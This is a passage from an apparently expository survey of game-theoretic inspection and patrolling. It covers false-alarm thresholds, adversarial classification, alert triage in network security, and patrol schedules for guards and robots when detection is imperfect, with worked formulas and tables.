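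*Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) describes a solution in two steps. The first step assumes that a violation occurs and fixes the false-alarm probability, then finds the best test against the best way of hiding the violation. The second step finds the best false-alarm probability and the probability that the operator commits a violation.

Avenhaus and Krieger (2020), in *Inspection Games over Time*, work out the case of one surprise inspection during a period of length T, followed by a final inspection that finds everything. The operator gains d for each unit of time that a violation goes undetected and pays b when the inspector detects it. If false alarms cost the operator nothing, a violation goes undetected for

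T × e^−(1 − α)

on average when both sides play well. This is T if the surprise inspection never detects anything and 0.37T if it always does. The operator complies if d times this amount is less than b. A further term adjusts the result when false alarms do cost the operator something.

In one of their numerical examples, T = 1, d = 9, b = 6 and s = 1.5. A false alarm costs the operator 1.5 and the inspector 3, and each unit of undetected time costs the inspector 10. Putting these numbers into their formulas gives:

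| False-alarm probability | Violations missed | Operator | Inspector's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 80% | violates | 8.2 |
| 4% | 60% | violates | 6.7 |
| 4.5% | 58% | complies | 0.14 |
| 10% | 41% | complies | 0.30 |

The operator switches from violating to complying when the false-alarm rate reaches about 4.3%. At that rate the test still misses more than half of all violations, but it deters the operator because the penalty is large compared with the gain. Of the customary rates, 1% would fail here and 5% would work, but neither is based on the operator's incentives. An inspector unsure of the exact switching point should accept a few more false alarms, since one extra percentage point adds 0.03 to the inspector's loss and a violation adds more than 6.

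Allowing more false alarms doesn't always improve deterrence. Operators who comply can still be falsely accused, and if nearly everyone is accused, they have less reason to comply. Avenhaus and Krieger show that deterrence may work only in a middle range of false-alarm probabilities, or not at all.

The inspector has to announce the probability and stick to it. If both sides choose at the same time, the operator still violates with some probability. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) finds that commitment also helps when inspections repeat. An inspectee who knows that the inspector has committed to its strategy acts legally as long as inspections remain. Avenhaus and Krieger say that nobody has yet applied their procedure for choosing the threshold, because it requires knowing both sides' payoffs.

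For monitoring that never ends, *Inspector Leadership Games* (1992) shows that if both players discount the future, the inspector can replace the overall error probabilities with two average run lengths, which are the average times to an alarm when the inspectee complies and when it doesn't. In the layout, the average time between false alarms at C is 1,000 turns, and always answering beats ignoring only against attackers whose patience is less than about a quarter of that time.

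### Thresholds that vary

*Optimal Thresholds for Anomaly-Based Intrusion Detection in Dynamical Environments* (Ghafouri, Abbas and colleagues, 2016) studies a water network where an attack does more damage per hour when demand is higher. Raising the detector's threshold reduces false alarms but delays detection. The attacker knows the threshold and chooses the hour to start.

For a fixed threshold, the algorithm tries every possible delay and finds the worst attack against each. For a varying threshold, it uses dynamic programming to find the cheapest schedule that keeps the damage within a set limit, and repeats this for every possible limit. For a period of T hours, the running time grows at most with the sixth power of T.

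When each false alarm adds 8 to the defender's loss, the best fixed threshold detects an attack after six hours and gives a total loss of 181.86 over the day. The best schedule of changing thresholds lowers that to 138.88, including 10 for each change. It is lax until hour 11, strict during the peak from hour 12 to 15, and slightly less strict after that.

Nearly all of the saving comes from reduced damage, which falls from 99 to 39. By subtraction, false alarms cost about 83 with the fixed threshold and at most 80 with the schedule. So the schedule mostly moves false alarms to the hours when a sensitive detector is worth having, and avoids few of them. The example is extreme, because the fixed threshold implies a false alarm in 43% of hours. When changing the threshold costs 45 or more, the best schedule never changes it.

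An attacker may also be able to change how suspicious it looks. Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio (2016), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification*, show that the defender should then choose at random among several thresholds. Each threshold flags every action that would be worth at least a certain amount to an attacker.

Suppose an intruder can take goods worth 1, 2 or 3, keeps them even if detected, and loses 4 when flagged. If the system always flags goods worth 3 and nothing else, the intruder takes goods worth 2. If it always flags goods worth 2 or 3, the intruder takes goods worth 1. The defender can also limit the intruder to an average gain of 1, whichever goods it takes, by flagging goods worth 3 half of the time, goods worth 2 a quarter of the time and goods worth 1 never. Honest users who handle goods worth 2 or 3 then cause far fewer false alarms than if the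 system always flagged those goods.

The intruder responds by imitating honest users. Among the actions it uses, it chooses each one in proportion to how often honest users choose it, because the defender would otherwise single out the actions it overuses. By Bayes' rule, each of these actions is then equally strong evidence of an attack, however suspicious it looked in past data.

### More alerts than anyone can check

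Computer networks raise far more alerts than analysts can investigate, so the defender has to decide which to check. An attacker can easily exploit a fixed order of priority. *Game theoretical modelling of network/cybersecurity* (2019) gives the example of a system that spends all its effort on high-value targets, so an attacker can freely hit moderate ones.

Tong and colleagues model the choice of which alerts to investigate as a zero-sum game. In each period the attacker sees the waiting alerts and chooses its attacks, which add more alerts. The defender then investigates as many alerts as its budget allows. An attack succeeds if the defender checks none of the alerts that attack caused. The attacker knows the defender's policy and past checks, but not the current random draw.

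The game is too large to solve directly, so they use reinforcement learning, in which a program improves a policy by trial and error. It works inside a method called double oracle:

1. Start with one simple policy for each player.
2. Solve the small game in which the players can use only the policies found so far.
3. Train a neural network to find each player's best reply to the other's mix of policies.
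4. Add the replies and repeat until neither player improves.

They tested the result with Suricata, an open-source intrusion detector, on recorded traffic with seven kinds of attack. To imitate a larger network, they multiplied the false alerts by 100, to about 91,800 every half hour. In one comparison, where the defender could check 1,000 alerts, the learned policy was 50% better than splitting the budget equally among alert types, which was itself much better than following Suricata's own priorities.

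Their figures show why the built-in priorities did so badly. Suricata gives top priority to a type of alert with 44,100 false alarms per half hour, and four of the seven attacks raise no top-priority alerts. An analyst who works down the list never reaches the alerts those four attacks cause.

The attacks also differ in how many alerts they raise. A brute-force password attack adds about 1,230 alerts to 7,200 false ones of the same type, so checking ten at random finds it 79% of the time. Heartbleed, an attack that reads a server's memory, adds only 4 alerts to a group of 1,600, so it takes about 520 random checks to have the same chance of finding it.

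By calculation, a fixed split based on these averages would catch each of the seven attacks at least 86% of the time if the attack came alone. This split puts 630 checks on the alert type that best reveals Heartbleed, 350 on the type that reveals denial-of-service attacks and 20 on the type that reveals brute force. The equal split catches Heartbleed only 37% of the time. Tong and colleagues don't compare their policy with a split like this one in the network test, so it is unclear how much of the 50% comes from learning and how much from weighting the alert types sensibly. An attacker who combines attacks is harder to catch, because an attack that raises many alerts can hide one that raises few.

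The learned policy performed only about 5% worse when the defender misjudged the attacker's budget. It also beat both alternatives against simpler attackers who spread their effort evenly or aimed for the most damage. *SAC-AP* (2022) keeps the game and the double-oracle method but uses a different learning algorithm.

Much of the research on alert screening leaves out attackers who adapt. A survey, *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), notes that one earlier method treats threats as static and another oversimplifies analysts. *Constraint-Aware Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning and Unsupervised Anomaly Detection for Security Operations* (2026) compares three ways of screening alerts under a cap on the share of harmless alerts passed on to analysts. That share was 0 for reinforcement learning, 0.007 for an autoencoder trained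 on harmless alerts, and 0.041 for a method that isolates unusual alerts. A method that passed on nothing would also score 0, so these figures mean little without the number of real threats each method found. The three methods favoured largely different alerts, which is a reason to combine them.

### A cap on false alarms in a network

The planner can also limit false alarms when choosing where to put sensors. *Resource-Aware Intrusion Detection in Infrastructure Networks* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies a defender who places sensors on the links of a network, such as corridors in a building. An attacker picks routes to one or more targets. The defender has limited money and computing capacity, and must keep the probability that at least one sensor raises a false alarm below a cap. If the sensors are independent and each has a 1% false-alarm probability, a cap of 10% allows at most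 ten sensors.

An attacker who can see the sensors can easily find its best route with an ordinary shortest-path search, because the probability of passing every sensor on a route undetected is a product, and taking logarithms turns it into a sum. Choosing the best places for the sensors is NP-hard, even with perfect sensors and no cap on false alarms.

A fast method called RADAR starts with the strongest sensor on every link. It then downgrades or removes sensors until the plan meets all the limits, preferring changes that bring the plan closest to meeting them for the least loss of protection. Finally, it tries upgrades and swaps. In 3,500 small cases, it found the best plan 47% of the time. Its average shortfall was 3.6% of the range between the worst and best possible results, compared with 43% for a method that adds sensors one at a time. RADAR's largest shortfall was 48%.

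Hiding the sensors can help. In one example with two routes and one perfect sensor, an attacker who sees the sensor takes the other route, and the defender scores −1. Placing the sensor at random and keeping its location secret raises the defender's average score to 0. But the attacker's problem is then NP-hard too, because the chance of getting through is an average over many possible placements. A single shortest-path search can no longer find the best route. A second method, which builds a smaller game from promising plans and routes, came within 0.5% of the full solution on average in the cases small enough to check.

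Lin and colleagues cap false alarms. In their model, nobody leaves a post to answer one, so the attacker has no reason to wait for a false alarm to draw a patroller away. A patrol planner would need a much stricter cap than theirs might suggest. If each turn had a 10% chance of a false alarm, a patroller that answered every alarm would make a needless trip about once every ten turns.

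## Spacing visits when a patroller can overlook an attack

Without alarms, a patroller can find an attack only by visiting the place while the attack is under way. When the visit detection probability q is below 1, repeat visits during the attack help, but each adds less than the one before because it matters only if all earlier visits failed. A planner with a limited number of visits therefore has to consider how to space them.

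### Why the number of visits should vary little

Suppose q is 0.5. If every attack meets exactly one visit, the patrol catches half of them. If half of all attacks meet two visits and the rest meet none, the average is still one visit per attack, but the patrol catches only 0.5 × 0.75, or 37.5%, of attacks.

Lin (2022), in *Optimal Patrol of a Perimeter*, proves the general rule that, for a fixed average number of visits during an attack, detection is most likely when that number varies as little as possible. If the average is 1.5, there should be one visit during half of all attacks and two during the other half.

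The proof rests on the shape of the curve 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ, the probability that n visits catch the attack. Visit number n + 1 adds q(1 − q)ⁿ, which shrinks as n grows, so the curve is concave: it rises ever more slowly. Write the average number of visits as m + f, where m is a whole number and f is a fraction below 1, and draw a straight line through the curve at m and m + 1. To the right of m + 1 the curve rises more slowly than the line, and to the left of m it drops away faster. For every whole number n, then,

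1 − (1 − q)ⁿ ≤ 1 − (1 − q)^m + (n − m) q(1 − q)^m.

Now average both sides over all the numbers of visits that an attack might meet. The average of n − m is f, so no schedule can catch an attack with probability above

1 − (1 − q)^m + f q(1 − q)^m.

A schedule reaches this limit if every attack meets either m or m + 1 visits, because the line touches the curve at those two points. If q is strictly between 0 and 1, no other schedule reaches it.

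The lemma lets us calculate the attacker's value in the small layout, A — B — w — C, when there are no alarms. In any two turns, the patroller can make at most two visits to A and B together. An attacker who chooses between A and B by tossing a coin and strikes at a random time therefore meets at most one visit on average, and the patroller catches it with probability at most q. The patroller can achieve q by alternating between A and B. By this calculation, the attacker's value is the larger of 1 − q and 0.3. Better detection helps the patroller until q reaches 0.7, after which the attacker goes to C.

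The rule still holds under some failures of independence. In the Cambodian experiments, some snares may have been better hidden than others. If q varies between attacks, the probability of catching an attack in n visits is an average of concave curves, so it is also concave. The best spacing therefore stays the same, although the patrol catches fewer attacks than the formula predicts from the average q. The rule can fail if a second visit raises the chance of detection more than the first, for example because the patroller recognises an attack only by noticing a change since the last visit.

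### Sending guards around a perimeter

In Lin's game, a defender sends patrollers around a perimeter and chooses when each one leaves, which way it goes and how fast. In the long run, the defender can send at most λ patrollers per unit of time. An attack takes time d wherever it happens, and each patroller who passes during the attack notices it with probability q, independently of the others.

An attacker who strikes at a random time meets at most λd patrollers on average, whatever the schedule. By the lemma, the defender catches it with probability at most

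1 − f(1 − q)^⌈λd⌉ − (1 − f)(1 − q)^⌊λd⌋,

where f is the fractional part of λd, and ⌊λd⌋ and ⌈λd⌉ are λd rounded down and up. This is the same limit as before in a different form.

Lin's schedule reaches the limit even if the attacker watches the patrollers pass. In every period of length d, ⌊λd⌋ patrollers pass at fixed moments. With probability f, one more patroller passes, also at a fixed moment.

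Suppose an attack takes an hour and the defender can afford a guard every 40 minutes on average, so λd is 1.5. One guard passes every hour on the hour. At half past, a second guard passes if a coin lands heads. Whenever the attack begins, the next hour contains one certain guard and one coin that the defender has not yet tossed. If q is 0.5, the defender catches the attack with probability

1 − 0.5 × 0.25 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.625.

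Two simpler schedules with the same number of guards do worse. If a guard passes exactly every 40 minutes, the attacker starts just after one has gone by. Only one guard then passes before the attack ends, so the defender catches the attacker with probability 0.5.

The other schedule uses Poisson timing, in which a guard is equally likely to appear at every moment, whatever has happened before. The attacker therefore gains nothing by watching, but the number of guards who arrive during an attack varies too much. About 22% of attacks meet no guard and 19% meet three or more. The defender catches the attack with probability 1 − e^(−λdq), which is about 0.53.

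By calculation, the three schedules compare as follows when λd is 1.5 and the attacker can see the guards:

| q | Lin's schedule | A guard every 40 minutes | Poisson timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| 0.5 | 0.625 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| 0.8 | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.78 |

A planner choosing between the two simpler schedules would need to know whether q is above or below about 0.58. Lin's schedule is at least as good as both at every q and depends only on λ and d, so the planner can choose it without knowing q. This is a considerable advantage because q is hard to measure. The planner still needs to estimate q to decide how many guards to hire.

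The attack time matters much more. If the planner prepares for an attack that takes an hour but it takes 45 minutes, the attacker can start just after the hour and meet only the guard due at half past, who may not come. The defender then catches the attack with probability 0.25, which is lower than with either simpler schedule. If the planner prepares for 45 minutes and the attack takes an hour, the probability is still 0.53. So the planner should use the shortest attack time it considers plausible.

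The extra guard must also come at a fixed time within the hour, although whether the guard comes at all must be unpredictable. If the time were random, the attacker could sometimes see the extra guard pass at one minute past the hour and strike at once. The attacker would then almost certainly meet only the next hourly guard.

### When being seen costs nothing

The limit on detection holds whether or not the attacker can see the guards, because the argument uses an attacker who ignores them. Guards in uniform can therefore do as well as guards in plain clothes. If the guards are hidden, even the 40-minute schedule reaches 0.625, provided the attacker knows nothing about when it started.

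On a perimeter, the defender can send every guard in the same direction at the same speed. Each spot then gets the same pattern of visits, delayed by the walking time from the gate. But this works only if the attacker sees only the guards who pass its position. Suppose a spot is an hour's walk from the gate and an accomplice watches the gate. If no extra guard leaves at 10:30, the attacker knows an hour ahead that none will pass the spot at 11:30. It attacks just after the 11:00 guard passes, and the defender catches it with probability 0.5 instead of 0.625.

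Alpern, Chleboun and Katsikas (2020), in *The Uniformed Patroller Game*, find that a patroller can do much worse when the attacker can see her. In their model, a single patroller protects n places, each one step from her base. She never overlooks an attack, and she chooses each move without remembering earlier ones. The attacker waits at the place it has chosen and can see her only when she is there.

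Suppose an attack takes two turns. If the attacker can't recognise the patroller, she can alternate between her base and a random place, which stops one attack in n when there are n places. If she wears a uniform, the attacker waits for her to leave the place he plans to attack and strikes in the second turn of her absence. By then she may be visiting another place, from which she can't get back in time. She does best to linger at her base about half the time, so that the attacker is less sure where she is. Even then, the uniform lowers her probability of stopping an attack from 10% to 2.6% with ten places, and by a factor of nearly four with many places.

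Alpern and colleagues attribute the difference from Lin's result to the patrollers' paths, which are fixed in Lin's game and unpredictable in theirs. In other words, an attacker in their game who sees the only patroller learns where that patroller will be next. In Lin's game, the guard who has just passed does not affect the next coin toss.

### Attacks that continue until someone finds them

*Robust Patrol in a Dispersed Environment* (Mellor, Glazebrook and colleagues, 2026) studies attacks that have no deadline, such as a hidden microphone that leaks conversations until someone removes it. The patroller tries to keep the average time to discovery short. It can search each place for as long as it likes, and its detection rate is constant while it searches. The attacker may know the schedule but never knows where the patroller is.

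Even spacing is also best when a patroller can overlook an attack. Mellor and colleagues prove that if a patroller visits a place twice per cycle, with a fixed total search time and cycle length, the two searches should be equally long and evenly spaced.

To see how much this matters, suppose the cycle lasts 12 hours, the patroller can spend two of them searching one place, and an hour's search finds an attacker 63% of the time. Their formula gives these averages:

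| How the patroller uses the two hours | Average time to discovery |
|---|---|
| One two-hour search | 7.3 hours |
| Two one-hour searches, with gaps of 1 and 9 hours | 7.0 hours |
| Two one-hour searches, with gaps of 5 hours | 6.3 hours |
| The same effort spread continuously over the cycle | 6.0 hours |

Another of their theorems shows that the last row is the best possible result. A patroller could achieve it only if moving between places took no time. Two evenly spaced visits already come close, so splitting the search into more visits would improve the result only slightly and add walking.

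### Robots that turn back at random

An attacker who sees the whole perimeter, like the accomplice at the gate, defeats any plan the defender fixes when a patroller departs. Agmon and colleagues assume such an attacker, so at each time step their robots either all continue straight ahead, with probability p, or all turn back. Turning back takes one time step, during which the robot stays in its segment.

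With imperfect sensors, the robots' later visits count as well as the first. If N is the number of visits that an attack meets, the robots catch it with probability

q P(N ≥ 1) + q(1 − q) P(N ≥ 2) + q(1 − q)² P(N ≥ 3) + …

The first term is the probability that the first visit happens and reveals the attack. The second is the probability that a second visit happens and reveals an attack the first missed, and so on. When q is 1, every term after the first is zero. As q falls, a return visit to a segment becomes more valuable relative to a first visit.

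A small example, calculated here, shows the effect on p. Robots stand five segments apart, all facing the same way, and an attack takes three turns. The four free segments between two robots are numbered 1 to 4, starting next to the robot that faces them. If the robots never turn back, that robot reaches segments 1 to 3 in time, but not segment 4.

The other robot faces away from segment 4. With probability p(1 − p), it turns around in the first time step and enters the segment in the second. In the third, it may turn around again, with probability 1 − p, and get another look at the segment. Segment 3 gets at most one visit, with probability p². The best p, which makes these two segments equally hard to attack, is 0.50 when q is 1 and about 0.55 when q is 0.5.

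| Segment attacked | q = 1, p = 0.50 | q = 0.5, p = 0.50 | q = 0.5, p = 0.55 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.625 | 0.391 | 0.407 |
| 2 | 0.250 | 0.156 | 0.186 |
| 3 | 0.250 | 0.125 | 0.152 |
| 4 | 0.250 | 0.156 | 0.152 |

The table gives the probability of catching the attack. When q is 0.5, second looks help segment 4 but not segment 3, so the robots should turn back a little less often. Keeping the p that suits perfect sensors would lower the weakest segment's probability from 0.152 to 0.125. The best p therefore depends on q, unlike Lin's schedule.

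Robots that never turned back would visit each segment an average of 0.6 times per attack. With that many visits, Lin's schedule would catch the attack with probability 0.30, about twice the robots' actual probability. The robots do worse mainly because the attacker sees all of them, but also because turning round takes time.

Their lack of memory may also make them less effective, since each choice ignores earlier ones. Agmon and colleagues leave open whether memory would help in their game. In a related game with a sequence of attacks, Sless Lin, Agmon and Kraus (2019) found that a longer history improved the results.

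### Staying evenly spaced

Agmon and colleagues argue that a team of robots should stay evenly spaced and turn together whether or not their sensors are perfect. The probability of catching an attack falls with the distance from the nearest robots, even when a later visit can catch an attack that an earlier one missed. The gaps between robots add up to the whole perimeter, so narrowing one gap widens another, and the attacker will use the widest. If each robot decided independently when to turn, two neighbours could move away from each other and widen the gap between them by two segments per time step.

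The lemma suggests another reason for the robots to turn together. In the example, one robot reaches segment 3 if the team goes straight three times, and its neighbour reaches it if the team turns back and then goes straight twice. These can't both happen when the robots share a random choice. If each robot chose separately, sometimes both would arrive during the same attack and sometimes neither would.

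The robots therefore need to communicate or start with the same seed for their random-number generators. The seed has to stay secret, because an attacker who had it could predict every turn.

### Filling in the table

For longer attacks, there are too many sequences of moves to list by hand. Agmon and colleagues count them in their workshop paper with a table that has a row for each turn. Each column stands for a distance between the attacked segment and a robot, together with the direction the robots are facing. The method works as follows:

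1. Put a probability of 1 in the first row, in the column for the attacked segment's starting position.
2. Fill in the next row from the one above. Move a share p of each entry to the column one segment further along, and a share 1 − p to the column for the same position with the robots facing the other way.
3. Multiply an entry by a marker, x, whenever it puts a robot in the attacked segment. An entry with x² then stands for a second visit.
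4. After the last turn of the attack, take only the two columns for a robot in the attacked segment, one for each direction. Add up their entries over all the rows, with separate totals for the terms with x, those with x² and so on. The totals are P(N ≥ 1), P(N ≥ 2) and so on.
5. Put these totals into the sum for the probability of catching the attack.

The table has roughly twice as many columns as there are segments between robots, so the computation for each attacked segment grows only with the number of segments times the attack time. If p is kept as a symbol, the result for each segment is a polynomial in p. The planner chooses the p at which the lowest of these curves is highest. That point is either the peak of one curve or the crossing of two, so a computer can check every peak and crossing. In the example, it was the crossing of the curves for segments 3 and 4.

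In the last step, the workshop paper multiplies the visit probabilities together. This is correct only if each probability is conditional on the previous visit, and the ones in the table are not. For example, if P(N ≥ 1) is 0.8, P(N ≥ 2) is 0.4 and q is 0.5, the correct answer is 0.50, but the printed formula gives 0.48.

The journal paper avoids the problem by adding a "caught" state to the table. Each time a robot looks at the attacked segment, a share q of the probability moves permanently into that state and the rest continues as before. The probability in the "caught" state at the end is the probability that the attack is detected.

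### Sensors that weaken with distance

A robot's camera may also see some way ahead. Agmon and colleagues describe such a sensor with a list of detection probabilities v₀, v₁, …, v_L, one for the robot's own segment and one for each of the L segments in front of it. The probabilities never rise with distance. While a robot is turning, it senses only its own segment.

The "caught" state handles this easily. When the attacked segment is i segments ahead, a share vᵢ of the probability moves into that state on that turn. The workshop paper's formula for the same case can't be right as printed, because it gives a detection probability of 1 whenever one of the possible looks never happens.

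Even a weak forward view can change which patrol is best. Suppose the robots in the example notice an attack in their own segment with probability 0.5 and one in the next segment with probability 0.3. If they never turn back, the robot behind can see segment 4 on the third turn. The weakest segment then has a detection probability of 0.3, about twice the 0.152 that the best random turning achieved without the forward view. If the forward view were perfect, each extra segment of range would compensate for attacks being one turn shorter.

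An open fence is harder to patrol than a closed loop because a robot has to retrace its path. In the journal paper, each robot covers its own stretch, and the gap between visits near the ends can be almost twice as long as on a loop. The probabilities also depend on the robot's position along its stretch, so the planner needs a separate p for each position.

### How much the attacker has seen

All the numerical examples in the journal paper assume perfect sensors, so they don't show how the best p changes as q falls. In these examples, the robots protect the weakest segment better when attacks take longer or the robots are closer together.

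Agmon and colleagues prove that if the attacker knows nothing about the patrol and picks a segment at random, robots with imperfect sensors should never turn back, however low q is. A segment that a robot has just searched without success is less likely to contain the attacker than one it hasn't searched. With eight segments and q = 0.5, the probabilities are 1/15 and 2/15. A robot should return during an attack only when the attacker knows enough to choose a segment that the robot would otherwise neglect.

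Agmon, Sadov and colleagues used human players to test how an attacker's knowledge affects the success of a patrol in *The Impact of Adversarial Knowledge on Adversarial Planning in Perimeter Patrol*. In a computer game, 68 volunteers tried to slip past simulated robots with perfect sensors, with more time to watch the patrol at each successive stage. The fixed circuit caught the most intruders when the players had seen nothing. A compromise between that circuit and a random patrol designed for an all-knowing attacker did best after a short look, and the random patrol did best after a long one.

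With 12 free segments between robots and an 11-turn attack, the fixed circuit catches 92% of intruders who choose a segment at random, compared with 57.5% for the random patrol. But the fixed circuit catches none of the intruders who choose its unprotected segment, while the random patrol catches about 43% at its weakest segment.

Even a small error by the attacker can change the best patrol. In the workshop paper's example, with robots eight segments apart and an attack of six turns, the best p is 0.70 against an attacker who always finds the weakest segment and 0.93 against one who picks at random among the three weakest.

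## Routing a patrol when places differ in how well attacks are seen

If q is the same everywhere on a perimeter, the guard needs only a timetable. On most sites q varies from place to place. A drone, for example, finds people more easily in desert than in forest. The planner then has to decide how many visits each place gets as well as how to space them out.

*Optimal Patrol to Uncover Threats in Time When Detection Is Imperfect* (Lin, Atkinson and Glazebrook, 2014) uses the graph and moves of the basic patrolling game. In each turn, the patroller inspects its current place and notices each attack under way there with probability q. An attack takes a random time of at most B turns, and F(t) is the probability that it finishes within t turns. If it finishes unnoticed, the defender loses π. Each place can have its own q, π and F.

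In the basic version, the attacker doesn't see the patroller and strikes each place with a known probability p, at a time the patroller can't predict. To calculate the average loss per attack, the model uses an endless series of attacks that arrive at random while the patrol continues. The arrival rate multiplies every patrol's losses by the same factor, so it doesn't affect which patrol is best.

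### Why the last visit is not enough

*A Graph Patrol Problem with Random Attack Times* (Lin, Atkinson and colleagues, 2013) had solved the same problem for a patroller that never overlooks an attack. Any attack under way at a place must then have begun since the patroller's last visit there. To choose its next move, the patroller needs to know only how long ago it last visited each place.

When q is below 1, some attacks survive a visit, so the number under way depends on earlier visits as well as the latest one. Suppose a thicket has a q of 0.4, attacks there last three turns, and an average of one begins each turn. If the patroller inspected the thicket last turn but not the turn before, an average of 2.2 attacks will be under way when it inspects again this turn. If it inspected in both turns, the average is 1.96. If q were 1, the average would be 1 in both cases.

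Lin and colleagues prove that the best next move depends only on where the patroller has been in the last B turns, not on what the patroller found there. Attackers arrive independently, so finding one gives no information about the others. The result would not hold for poachers who set snares in lines, because finding one snare makes it more likely that there are others nearby.

### The exact solution and its size

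The problem is a Markov decision process, a model in which each choice brings a loss and leads to a new state, and the state contains everything about the past that still matters. Here the state lists the places the patroller inspected in the last B − 1 turns. Each move adds a place to the list and drops the oldest.

For each place, the expected loss over one turn is

C = πp [ ∫₀¹ F(1 − t) dt + Σₘ (1 − q)^v(m) ∫ₘ^(m+1) (F(t + 1) − F(t)) dt ],

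where m runs from 0 to B − 1. The first integral covers attacks that begin and finish between two inspections, which nobody can catch. The sum covers attacks that began between m and m + 1 turns before the coming inspection and would finish within a turn after it. The number v(m) counts the visits to the place in the last m turns, plus one if the patroller goes there next. Such an attack succeeds only if every one of those visits overlooks it. If all attacks take exactly d turns, where d is a whole number, the formula shrinks to πp(1 − q)^v, where v is the number of visits in d consecutive turns.

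A linear program then finds the lowest average loss per turn, g. It maximizes g subject to

g + h(s) ≤ C(s, i) + h(s′)

for every state s and every move i, where s′ is the state that the move leads to. C(s, i) is the loss over all places together, and h(s) measures how much worse than average it is to start from s. Since chance plays no part in the moves, the best patrol ends up repeating a fixed cycle.

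The number of states grows quickly, reaching n^(B−1) when n places are all connected to one another. Seven places and attacks of up to seven turns give 7⁶ = 117,649 states with seven moves each, or 823,543 constraints. Lin and colleagues could solve fully connected maps of up to 6 places and lines of up to 9. The 2013 paper, which assumed perfect detection, had reached 7 and 14. One way to keep the history short is to give the patroller a small memory and tune its choices by gradient methods. Lin and colleagues instead keep the history but score each place separately.

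### A price for each visit

The score is called an index, and the patroller goes to the neighbouring place that has the highest one. The derivation runs as follows:

1. Ignore the map. Let the patroller visit any place at any moment, even several at once, as long as it makes no more than one visit per turn on average. This can only lower the loss, so it also gives a lower bound for the real problem.
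2. Replace the limit on visits with a price w for each visit. The places no longer compete, and each can be treated as a customer that buys visits until another would cost more than it saves.
3. Find the best visits for one place at that price. They should be evenly spaced, for the same reason as in Lin's perimeter patrol, so only the interval y remains to be chosen.
4. Reverse the question, and find the price w(y) at which a given interval y is the best choice. The more neglected a place is, the higher the price it would pay.
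5. Convert the place's actual visit history into an equivalent interval, and use the price for that interval as the index.

Overlooked attacks complicate step 3, because a visit no longer gives the place a fresh start. Lin and colleagues get round this by pretending that each inspection finds either all the attacks under way, with probability q, or none of them. Each attack still has the same chance of being found, so the average loss is the same, but every successful inspection now clears the place. The probability that the first success comes on visit n is q(1 − q)^(n−1). The average loss per turn, including the price of visits, is therefore

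[ πpq² Σₙ (1 − q)^(n−1) ∫₀^(ny) F(s) ds + w ] / y.

Setting the derivative with respect to y to zero gives the price:

w(y) = πpq² Σₙ (1 − q)^(n−1) ∫₀^(ny) (F(ny) − F(s)) ds.

If every attack takes exactly d turns, this reduces to

w = πpd × q(1 − q)^k,

where k is the number of visits that every attack is certain to meet. The last factor, q(1 − q)^k, is the probability that one more visit catches an attack that the first k visits missed.

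### When a lower q earns more visits

Suppose the patroller guards a clearing, where q is 0.8, and the thicket, where q is 0.4. The two are neighbours, equally valuable and equally likely to be attacked. By calculation, each further visit during an attack adds this much to the probability of catching it:

| Visit during an attack | Clearing, q = 0.8 | Thicket, q = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.80 | 0.40 |
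| Second | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| Third | 0.03 | 0.14 |

If attacks take one turn, the patroller can make only one visit during an attack and should spend every turn in the clearing. If attacks take two turns, it should alternate between the clearing and the thicket. If they take three, it should repeat the cycle clearing, thicket, thicket. It then makes one visit during every attack on the clearing and two during every attack on the thicket. No patrol does better, because these are the three most valuable visits in the table.

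When the attack odds are fixed, a place with a low detection probability q gets fewer visits if visits are scarce and more if they are plentiful. The first visit is worth most where detection is nearly certain, the second where q is 1/2, and the third where q is 1/3.

The best cycle misses 28% of three-turn attacks, compared with 30% for simple alternation and 32% for a cycle that visits the clearing twice for each visit to the thicket. A planner who assumed perfect detection would have no reason to prefer the best cycle, since any cycle that visits both places at least once every three turns would then catch every such attack.

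### Two ways to read a visit history

Visits are seldom evenly spaced, so step 5 needs a rule for converting a history of visits into an equivalent interval. Lin and colleagues' first index does this by matching the number of attacks under way. If the history leaves 2.2 attacks under way on average, the equivalent interval is the one that would leave 2.2 at every visit.

The second index also accounts for how soon those attacks will finish. It calculates how many would be under way one turn later if nobody visited, then matches this number and the current one to an imaginary place where an attack is equally likely to end at any moment, however long it has lasted. An explicit formula gives the value of a visit there.

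For three-turn attacks, the indices work out as follows, in units of πp:

| Visits in the last two turns | Clearing, first index | Clearing, second index | Thicket, first index | Thicket, second index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.40 | 2.40 | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| Two turns ago only | 0.48 | 0.18 | 0.72 | 0.48 |
| Last turn only | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.43 | 0.40 |

Suppose the patroller inspected the clearing two turns ago and the thicket last turn. Under the first index, the clearing scores 0.48 and the thicket 0.43, so the patroller goes to the clearing and then alternates between the two forever. Under the second, the thicket scores 0.40 and the clearing 0.18, so the patroller goes back to the thicket. Following the second index produces the best cycle.

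With one new attack per turn at each place, both have an average of 2.2 attacks under way at that moment. But an average of only 0.2 attacks in the clearing will finish within the next turn, compared with 0.6 in the thicket, where more old attacks have survived. The first index can't reflect that difference. The 2013 paper proves that its simpler index is optimal for any two places when detection is perfect. This example shows that the guarantee doesn't apply to the first index when the patroller can overlook attacks.

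### Looking more than one step ahead

On a sparse map, going to the neighbour with the highest index can trap the patroller. If the only way out of a dead end leads through a place that hardly anyone attacks, the dead end may always have the higher index.

The remedy is to compare whole paths of a few steps. For each path, the planner treats the indices of the places left unvisited in each turn as penalties and adds them up. The patroller takes the first step of the path with the lowest total, then the planner repeats the calculation.

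Adding up the indices of the visited places as rewards can make the patroller wait for an index to rise. Lin and colleagues give an example from 2013 with perfect detection, in which attacks take 2 turns at one place and 2.5 at the other. Alternating between the two places catches every attack. A patroller that looks two steps ahead for rewards stays longer at the first place because the second place's index will rise from 0.9 to 2.25, and it misses 15% of attacks. On lines of six places, patrols that looked up to three steps ahead had miss rates 4.2% above the lowest possible with rewards and 0.5% above it with penalties.

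Looking more steps ahead can occasionally give a worse patrol, so the planner computes a cycle for each number of steps up to a limit and keeps the best one. In 2014, Lin and colleagues set the limit at one plus the average distance between places, rounded down. The limit matters most on lines and other sparse maps.

### Assuming the later visits

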